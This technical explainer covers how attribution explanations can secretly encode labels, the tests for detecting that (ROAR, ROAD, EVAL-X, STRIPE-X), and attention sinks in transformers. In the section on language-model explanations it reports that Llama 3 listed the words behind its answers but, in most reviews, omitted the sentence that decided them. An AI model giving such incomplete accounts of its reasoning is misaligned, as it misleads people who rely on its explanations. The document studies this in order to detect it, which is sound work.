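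## How can a shortcut be detected in finished explanations?

SUWR prevents leakage by design, but people who check explanations often did not choose the method that produced them. They have the inputs, the masks and the labels. The simplest test is to train a classifier on the masks alone. If it predicts the labels well, the masks carry information about them.

### Predicting the label from the mask alone

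This test works for the code that highlights the first word of a positive text and the last word of a negative one. In the five-word example, a classifier that sees only the mask would be right 89.6% of the time. But a classifier can do just as well with a mask that highlights the right features. For example, a mask that covers exactly the ink of a handwritten 7 has the shape of a 7, so a classifier can recognise the digit from the mask, even though the highlighted pixels are the ones that form it.

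Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much ordinary masks can reveal about an image's class. They used eight gradient-based methods to compute importance maps for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a network on masks that recorded only which pixels ranked highest. With masks from the most revealing method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. None of the eight methods trains a selector together with a predictor, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of a learned code.

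The test can also miss an encoding. Suppose an example has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ with 90% probability if $c$ is 1, and copies $b$ with 90% probability if $c$ is 0. An explanation shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second, but never shows $c$. The mask reveals $c$, which by itself is unrelated to the label, so a mask classifier is right only half of the time. But the mask does help predict the label when combined with the visible value. If $a$ is visible and equals 1, that value alone implies a 70% chance that the label is 1. Someone who also knows that $a$ is shown only when $c$ is 1 can raise this to 90%.

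### A definition of encoding

The example comes from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, who define encoding by comparing these two probabilities. Let $x_v$ stand for the values of the inputs in a set $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the explanation selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some share of examples above zero, it selects a set $v$ with values $a$ such that

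$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In words, someone who already knows the values can learn more about the label from whether the explanation chose those inputs. If an explanation doesn't encode, then for practically every example

$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)=q(y\mid x_v=a)$$

where $q$ stands for probabilities in the data. This is the same equality that Oosterhuis and colleagues require for a selection without label leakage.

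With the first-word and last-word code, choosing the first word raises the chance of a positive label from 50% to 89.6%, so the explanation encodes. An explanation that shows the second and third words of every text doesn't encode, because $E_v$ is always 1 and therefore carries no information.

A selection can also vary between examples without encoding the label. Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only if the visible values don't already determine which inputs the explanation chose and the choice adds information about the label. Suppose the label is the half of a photograph, left or right, that contains an object, and the mask selects the object's pixels. The mask predicts the label perfectly, but the selected pixels already show which side the object is on, so the choice adds no information. A selector that tosses a coin to decide between two words doesn't encode the label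 either, because the toss is unrelated to the label.

Even a natural-looking explanation that highlights exactly the ink of a digit can encode by the definition. On a seven-segment calculator display, a 3 lights five segments, and an 8 and a 9 light the same five and more. If all digits are equally common, knowing that those five segments are lit gives a one-in-three chance of a 3. Knowing that the explanation highlights exactly the lit segments makes the 3 certain, because the other two must be dark. To avoid encoding, the explanation would have to show the dark segments as well. Handwritten digits probably have less of this problem, since the grey edges of a stroke reveal where it ends.

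Puli and colleagues describe explanations that don't encode as "what you see is what you get". If such an explanation lets us predict a label with 90% confidence, the highlighted values alone justify that confidence. An explanation that encodes can change for reasons it doesn't show. In a noiseless version of the three-bit example, when $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, the label is 1 and the explanation shows $b=1$. If only $c$ changes, the label becomes 0 and the explanation shows $a=0$. A reader who compares the two explanations can't tell that $c$ caused the change. An explanation that doesn't encode can still be useless, for example if it always highlights a neutral first word.

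### Post-hoc accuracy and ROAR

An arbitrary code usually scores badly on post-hoc accuracy, because the black-box model never learned it. But a review with 390 of its 400 words blanked out is unlike the model's training data, so the model's answer may mean little. Suppose the model gives a review that contains only "and" a 51% chance of being positive, and one that contains only "the" a 49% chance. A selector with access to the model's original answers can highlight "and" in the reviews the model classed as positive and "the" in the rest, and score 100%. A selection of informative words can also score badly if the unfamiliar blanks change the model's answer.

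*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with the unfamiliar inputs:

1. Rank the inputs of every training and test example by importance.
2. Replace the top share, such as 30%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples. A sharp fall suggests that the ranking found the important inputs.

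The new model is trained on inputs with blanks, so they are familiar to it, but it can also learn to predict the label from them. Rong and colleagues give the example of images labelled by whether an object is on the left or right. A good importance map ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR removes them first and leaves a blank patch on that side. The position of the patch leaks the label, so the new model's accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. If we instead remove the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts in the map's favour, so the same leak improves its score. Redundant inputs are a problem even without a leak, since accuracy may not fall until ROAR has removed every copy.

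Rong and colleagues split the information that the altered image $x'$ contains about the class $C$ into parts, with $M$ for the mask:

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixel values add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who has the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's own information counts in full.

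An explanation that omits the switch, $c$, can also get a perfect ROAR score. In the three-bit example, removing $a$ when $c$ is 1 leaves $b$ and $c$, which together carry no information about the label, so the new model can do no better than chance. Puli and colleagues prove this for ROAR and for a variant that deletes the selected inputs instead of blanking them.

### Making the removed pixels harder to find

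Rong and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAD, or "remove and debias". They replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together. They add a little noise so that a network can't recognise replaced pixels by their exact fit to the formula. A network trained to find the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when those pixels all had one fixed value, but struggled much more with these averages.

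The change made the rankings of the eight methods far more consistent. The correlation between the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and those from removing the least important first rose from −0.01 with fixed values to 0.61 with the averages. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the team used the averages, so ROAD leaves it out and tests the original classifier. Without retraining, there is no new model that could learn the code, and the time to evaluate one method fell from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

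Agreement between two orders of removal doesn't prove that either ranking is right. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a weakness in both tests. In a 2026 workshop version, they blurred importance maps with a standard filter. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. This is probably because pixels are removed in solid blocks when the map is blurred. On photographs of birds, ROAR accuracy was 71% after removing half of each image as randomly scattered pixels and 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same size, although neither choice used the model.

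Researchers still use ROAD, with different degrees of caution. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD's averages as effectively removing the mask's information, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD as a "leakage-aware" check. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) treats it as a complement to ordinary deletion tests, because it reduces some artefacts but does not eliminate every effect of altered inputs. The cautious reading fits the original analysis better, because no replacement can make the image and the mask fully independent if both depend on the class.

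### EVAL-X, a judge trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to give the probability of the label from the selected values alone. Its judge learns from the same kind of random masks as REAL-X's predictor. If training succeeds, the judge knows $q(y\mid x_v)$ for every set $v$. The score of an explanation is the judge's average log-probability for the correct label:

$$\text{EVAL-X}(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x_v)\big]$$

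One judge can score any number of explanation methods, whereas ROAR must train new models for each. Because the judge never learns the selector's code, it could also expose the shortcut in L2X's one-pixel explanations of handwritten digits. On the chest X-rays, L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

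Puli and colleagues prove that any explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is free of encoding, and they call this guarantee weak detection. To reach that score, the highlighted values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so knowing which values were chosen adds no further information about the label. EVAL-X doesn't achieve strong detection, which would require every explanation without encoding to score higher than every explanation with it.

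The difference matters when explanations have to be short. If an explanation of the three-bit example can show only one input, showing $a$ or $b$ depending on $c$ scores −0.44, always showing $a$ scores −0.61, and always showing $c$ scores −0.69. The best-scoring explanation under this limit is therefore one that encodes.

Accuracy would not reveal the problem. With $a$ or $b$ visible, the judge gives its answer only 70% confidence, but that answer is right 90% of the time, just as often as if $c$ were visible too. The log-probability is lower, at −0.44 instead of −0.33. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found several encodings that matched the best possible explanation in accuracy and AUROC, so an evaluation with EVAL-X should also report the log-probability.

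The theorem also assumes a perfect judge. Suppose a label depends on whether two bits differ, and two other inputs are noise. If a badly trained judge always outputs 1 when only the first noise input is visible and 0 when only the second is, a selector can get a perfect score by highlighting whichever noise input triggers the correct label.

### Charging for what the choice reveals

Puli and colleagues add a penalty to EVAL-X and call the result STRIPE-X. The penalty, called ENCODE-METER, measures how much the choice and the label reveal about each other once the values are known:

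$$\phi(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\big],\qquad \text{STRIPE-X}(e)=\text{EVAL-X}(e)-\alpha\,\phi(e)$$

The penalty is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. It can be estimated by training a classifier to predict from the visible values whether the explanation selected a given set, sometimes with the label and sometimes without. If the label improves the predictions, the selection and the label are linked.

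With a perfect judge, an explanation without encoding can't score below a baseline that ignores the input and gives each class its overall probability. For two equally common classes, the baseline scores −0.69. The paper proves that, for any given explanation that encodes, a large enough $\alpha$ pushes its score below the baseline. This makes STRIPE-X a strong detector, but the necessary $\alpha$ depends on the explanation.

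Puli and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 in all their experiments. For the first-word and last-word code in the five-word example, this gives about −7.9, far below the threshold. The selector that highlights a random middle word on the majority's side has an EVAL-X score of −0.367 and a penalty of 0.0157, which gives −0.68. This selector encodes by the definition, yet it narrowly passes, and it would fail with an $\alpha$ of 21. Checking the penalty itself is therefore safer than treating a pass as proof that a selector doesn't encode.

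An image test used pictures made of four square patches. Two patches were coloured, and the other two each showed a cat or a dog. The colour determined which of the two animals supplied the label. Higher values are better in all three columns, and the ROAR column gives the retrained model's log loss.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
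| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of two colour patches, as a code for the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The one patch that best supports the predicted label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that counts, without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encodings the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but puts two encodings above the lower animal, an uninformative choice that encodes nothing. STRIPE-X separates the encodings from the non-encoding explanations. The judge was far from perfect, since the colour and the right animal completely determine the label and should have allowed a score of 0. The differences were large enough to show despite that error, but the researchers built these encodings deliberately, and a weaker one might not stand out.

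They also trained REAL-X to select a single patch. In every picture it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour, so it encoded despite its random-mask training. One patch couldn't show both. In the earlier synthetic tasks, REAL-X could select as many inputs as it needed, which helps to explain why it did select the switch there.

### Explanations written by a language model

An explanation can encode without any joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, 10,000 artificial reviews. The first sentence of each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. The second either confirmed this or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The researchers prompted the model to give the sentiment about the film and the words behind its answer, listing as few words as possible but including every word it had looked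 at.

In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. When the researchers changed only the second sentence of one review, the model listed "resplendent" instead of "hollow". On the five most common selections, its explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.50 and a penalty of 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, well below −0.69.

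In both examples, the listed words left out something that decided the answer. Two examples don't show how often this happens with other prompts or newer models. The request for as few words as possible may have encouraged the omission, and everyday reviews rarely contain an instruction to swap adjectives.

### A procedure for checking a selector

Someone who can run the selector and train a few models could combine these tests as follows.

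1. Decide whether the explanations concern the true labels or a black-box model's outputs, and use that target throughout. Collect explanations for examples that the selector did not train on. With the wrong target, an explanation that correctly reflects the model's mistakes will look uninformative.

2. Train a classifier on the masks alone. A high score is a reason to look further, but honest masks that follow the shape of an object also produce one. A score at chance level doesn't rule out an omitted switch, or a code such as highlighting "and" for positive reviews and "the" for negative ones.

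3. Train a judge on random masks, many of them as sparse as the explanations. Record its log-probability for the correct label on the explanations and on the full inputs. If the explanations do better, *Don't be fooled* gives two possible causes: the explainer had access to the true label, or the judge's estimates are poor. Separate models trained for a few fixed masks can help to check the judge.

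4. Train a second predictor on the selector's own masked inputs and compare its log loss with the judge's. With perfect models, the gap is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. In the five-word example, the selector that sides with the majority gives 0.334 against 0.367. The second predictor has an easier task than the judge, so part of a gap may come from better training. Repeating the comparison with random masks of the same size shows how large that part is. ENCODE-METER is an alternative if the selector uses only a few different masks, but with ten words chosen from 400, almost every mask occurs once and the estimate becomes unreliable.

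5. For suspicious examples, replace the hidden inputs with other plausible values and run the selector again. If its choice changes, a hidden input influenced it. The influence may be harmless if that input is unrelated to the label, and unrealistic replacements can cause changes that real data never would. A few replacements can also miss an influence that appears only in rare combinations.

6. If the explanations are supposed to describe a black-box model, test them on that model with replacements that blend in, as ROAD does for images. Include random blocks and a blurred copy of each importance map in the comparison. If these do as well as the original map, its score may come from the shape of the removed region. Averages of neighbouring pixels have no obvious equivalent for words or for columns in a table, where poor replacements can bring back the unfamiliar inputs that make post-hoc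 accuracy hard to trust.

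## Do combinatorial shortcuts explain odd attention patterns in transformers?

Transformers often put much of their attention on tokens that carry little meaning. The best-known example is BERT, an early transformer trained to predict hidden words. Many of its attention weights fall on commas, full stops and SEP, the separator token that marks the end of each stretch of text in its input. Bai and colleagues cite this pattern in their 2021 paper and present combinatorial shortcuts as "one root cause" of such results. But they ran their experiments on small attention classifiers with fixed word vectors and on L2X, not on BERT. Their claim is still a hypothesis for transformers, and there are strong competing explanations.

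For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each up to 128 tokens long, through BERT's base version. This model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to SEP. SEP occurs twice in a passage, so an even spread would give it about 1/64. Early layers attended heavily to a different special token at the start of the text, and the deepest layers to commas and full stops.

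In the default-token experiment, the evidence for a code was the gap between positive and negative reviews. Clark and colleagues averaged over all their text rather than comparing passages by the word BERT would have to guess, so their figures can't show such a gap.

### What a code would need in a transformer

For the weight on SEP to act as a code, it would have to vary with the answer. The answer is the hidden word for BERT, the next token for a model that writes text, and the class for a classifier. Later layers would also have to use that variation. Leaving out a few other operations, one attention layer changes the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ as follows:

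$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_h\Big(\alpha_i^h v^h+(1-\alpha_i^h)\,c_i^h\Big)$$

For each head $h$, $\alpha_i^h$ is the weight on SEP, $v^h$ is SEP's value, and $c_i^h$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If $v^h$ is a fixed vector of reasonable length, later layers could detect $\alpha_i^h$ from how much of $v^h$ reaches them. Even if $v^h$ is zero, $\alpha_i^h$ controls how much the other tokens contribute. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts their total weight from 0.4 to 0.1.

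The term $x_i$ on the right is the residual connection, which passes the old vector on unchanged. It makes a code in the attention weights much less useful, because later layers can read information directly from the vector that helped to set those weights. In Bai and colleagues' classifier, the encoder could influence the predictor only through the attention weights. Ordinary transformer training also doesn't penalize each token that gets through, so a model gains nothing by hiding content.

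A code is still possible, because all the layers train together on one loss. Each layer acts as a predictor for the masks of earlier layers and as a selector that produces its own. A code would be hard to find because BERT's 144 heads compute about 2.4 million attention weights for a passage of 128 tokens. The next layer also receives the sum of twelve heads' outputs, so one head can duplicate or cancel another's signal, and changing a single head may have no visible effect.

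### Heads with nothing to add

Clark and colleagues proposed that heads attend to SEP as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words other than nouns have no such verb, and in this head most of their attention goes to SEP.

They also considered whether SEP gathers information about the whole passage for other tokens to read. If so, SEP should attend widely, but more than 90% of its attention goes to the two SEP tokens. Finally, they measured how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss.

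The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gradient for a single weight holds the other weights fixed. It measures only the effect of adding more of SEP's value, so if that value is close to zero, the gradient is too, whatever the weight does in the model. Softmax weights sum to 1, so in a running model any weight taken from SEP must go to other tokens. A no-op depends on this effect, and the gradient leaves it out.

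Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that SEP can have a lot of weight but little effect because a heavy weight on a short vector adds little. They measured the length of each token's weighted vector in BERT and found that the contributions of SEP, commas and full stops were generally small. Across SEP tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so heavier weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

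BERT appears to discount common words in the same way. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06), so a heatmap of weights alone does not show the discounting.

These measurements support the no-op account well for SEP but less well for punctuation, where attention weight and vector length offset each other only loosely. They also measure only size, and a short vector can still carry information that later layers could amplify if the signal were reliable.

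### Why softmax needs somewhere to put the weight

Researchers have studied the same behaviour since 2023 under the name attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and defines a sink as a token that receives a very large weight but carries little information. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In image models, sinks form on patches of plain background. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant, so the model puts the surplus weight where it does no harm.

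Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of this for a simple task. Each sequence begins with a fixed start token, and one of the later tokens is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. The argument for a single layer runs roughly like this:

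1. Away from the trigger, the weights still sum to 1 but the output must be zero.
2. If ordinary tokens received much of that weight, their values would have to be close to zero.
3. The model could then no longer report their average at the trigger, because it needs those same values.
4. The weight must therefore go to the start token, whose own value can safely be zero.

As the error shrinks, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger. The result for models with several layers is weaker, guaranteeing a strong sink in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly with no sink. It uses ReLU attention, in which the weights need not sum to 1. Trained models also developed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

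The behavior of heads in real models can resemble this task. Ran-Milo points to a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and to one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. In both heads the sink's weight depends on the input, so it carries information. An observer could tell computer code from Wikipedia text from the second head's weight on the first token. That meets one condition for the weights to act as a code, although the head may only be switching off.

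A head can also be switched off without a sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) points out that a position can put its weight on itself instead, and finds that this pattern is common in pretrained transformers. The mechanism that produces sinks also differs between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the parts of GPT-2 that produce its sink, and notes that other models have sinks without one or another of those parts. A single root cause, whether a shortcut or something else, is therefore unlikely to explain all odd attention.

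### Sinks that pass something on

Some sinks do have an effect on the output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied transformers for images and separated no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, which add nearly the same vector to many positions at once. For a no-op they prove a limit on the length of the sink's value $v_s$:

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

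Here the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. If the sink has 95% of the weight, the output has length at most 0.01, and the longest value has length 1, then the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.06. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a large image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in the deeper layers had values of ordinary length.

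They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final image vectors. For no-op sinks, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink's value from another image made little difference. Removing the attention to the sink was much more disruptive. This fits the formula for a head's output, since the value of a no-op sink hardly matters, but the weight on it keeps other content out of the output.

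Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the results substantially, but replacing it with the value from another image had a much smaller effect. The sink's value must therefore be largely the same for every image. If later layers get any information about a particular image from the sink, most of it would have to be in the attention weight, as it was for the token "A" in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Alternatively, the sink may just add a useful constant. The experiments swapped values between images but not weights, so they don't show which explanation is right.

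Gating, one of several changes to the attention layer, provides another test. It multiplies a head's output by learned numbers that depend on the input, so the head can be switched off directly. In a large image transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image. If those sinks had encoded the answer, there would have been no reason for them to vanish when heads could be switched off directly. Classification accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, barely changed (60.2% without gating and 61.0% with it), so the model did not need the sinks.

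However, gating also raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding a separate channel for information shared by all positions brought this down to 0.53, with an accuracy of 60.6%. Registers, which are extra tokens with no content of their own, mostly moved the sinks onto themselves. None of these changes makes the remaining weights safe to read as importance. A gate is also a learned mask, so a code could in principle move from the sink's weight into the gate.

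Models that combine images and text offer some evidence against codes that depend on the attention weight of a particular token. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026) reports that in models with full attention, removing an image token that acts as a sink shifts its weight to a sink in the text and leaves the answers nearly the same. A code in that image token's weight should have failed, though a code in the total weight on all sinks could have survived, since the total would hardly have changed.

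### One task, many attention patterns

An odd pattern may also have no particular function. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on a language of nested brackets, in which "({})" is correct and "({)}" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to know which opening bracket is still unmatched, but attention usually did not fall on that bracket.

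They proved that a two-layer model can solve the task with many different attention patterns, provided that its first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth. A bracket pair that has closed should not affect what comes next, so the contributions of its two halves must cancel. Equal weights achieve this if the two values are 1 and −1, but if the values are 1 and −3, the opening bracket needs three times the weight of the closing one. The ratio can be almost anything, as long as it is the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair and the values compensate for it. Even a model that spreads attention evenly over all tokens can solve the task.

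The trained models varied, as the theory allows. Wen, Li and colleagues trained a two-layer model from 40 random starting points and compared the attention patterns on one string of brackets by adding up the squared differences between the attention weights. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. All the models predicted the last bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth in a simple format, the difference fell to 0.24, so how much the patterns can vary depends a good deal on the model's design.

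The evenly spread model also needs a start token. Without one, it can't distinguish "({" from "({({", because the average over the tokens is the same. With one, the start token gets 1/3 of the attention in the shorter string and 1/5 in the longer one. The difference matters if the language allows at most four levels of nesting, because then only the longer string must close a bracket next. This bears on shortcuts because later layers use the weight on the start token, whose content never changes. The model is counting, which is a legitimate way to solve the task, but a heatmap of its attention would show nothing useful.

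This kind of freedom can't fully explain BERT's attention patterns. Clark and colleagues found similar attention to special tokens in a second version of BERT, which suggests a systematic cause. A no-op explains this well because SEP is always present and never hidden during training, but those properties would also make SEP convenient for carrying a code.

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about a sink:

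| | Code for the answer | No-op | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sink's value | any length | close to zero | ordinary |
| What its weight varies with | the answer | whether the head has anything to add | may hardly vary |
| Effect of swapping in its value from another input | small | small | small, unless the value describes the input |
| Effect of giving the head an off switch | sink stays, or the code moves to the switch | sink disappears | sink stays |

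On present evidence, the no-op account fits SEP in BERT and many of the sinks in newer models better than the code account does. Nobody seems to have shown that later layers of BERT read the answer from SEP's weight. Clark and colleagues trained a separate program to work out sentence structure from BERT's attention weights and ordinary word vectors, and it linked 77% of words to the right partner. So the weights contain a lot of information about grammar, but we can't tell from this result whether BERT itself recovers that information from them.

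A no-op and a code can also occur in the same head. Suppose a head in a sentiment classifier attends to negative words when there are any and to SEP otherwise. The weight on SEP might be 0.3 in "a dull film" and 0.9 in "a lovely film". The weight then predicts the class almost perfectly, even though the head is only detecting negative words. Later layers may respond to the content of "dull". They may also have learned to treat high weight on SEP as evidence for "positive", which would be a partial shortcut. Comparing SEP's weight between the two classes can't distinguish these cases.

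An experiment could do so by holding the token content fixed:

1. On new reviews, record the head's weight on SEP, the content it passes on from the other words, and the vector already at that position. Test whether the weight improves a prediction of the model's output beyond the content and the vector. An improvement would show that the weight has extra information, but not that the model uses it.
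2. Replace the content from the other words with the vector of a neutral word such as "film", in every review. Leave the weight on SEP as it was, so that only the amount of neutral content varies.
3. Exchange the weights on SEP between positive and negative reviews, and rescale the neutral content to match. If the model's answers follow the exchanged weights, later layers are reading the weight itself. If the head was only a no-op, the answers should not move consistently towards either class.
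4. Exchange weights between reviews of the same class as a control, choosing changes of the same size. This shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.
5. Repeat the exchange for all the heads in a layer together, in case other heads make up for a change in one.

A sentiment classifier built on BERT would be the easiest place to begin, because it has two possible answers, whereas BERT's original task has about 30,000.
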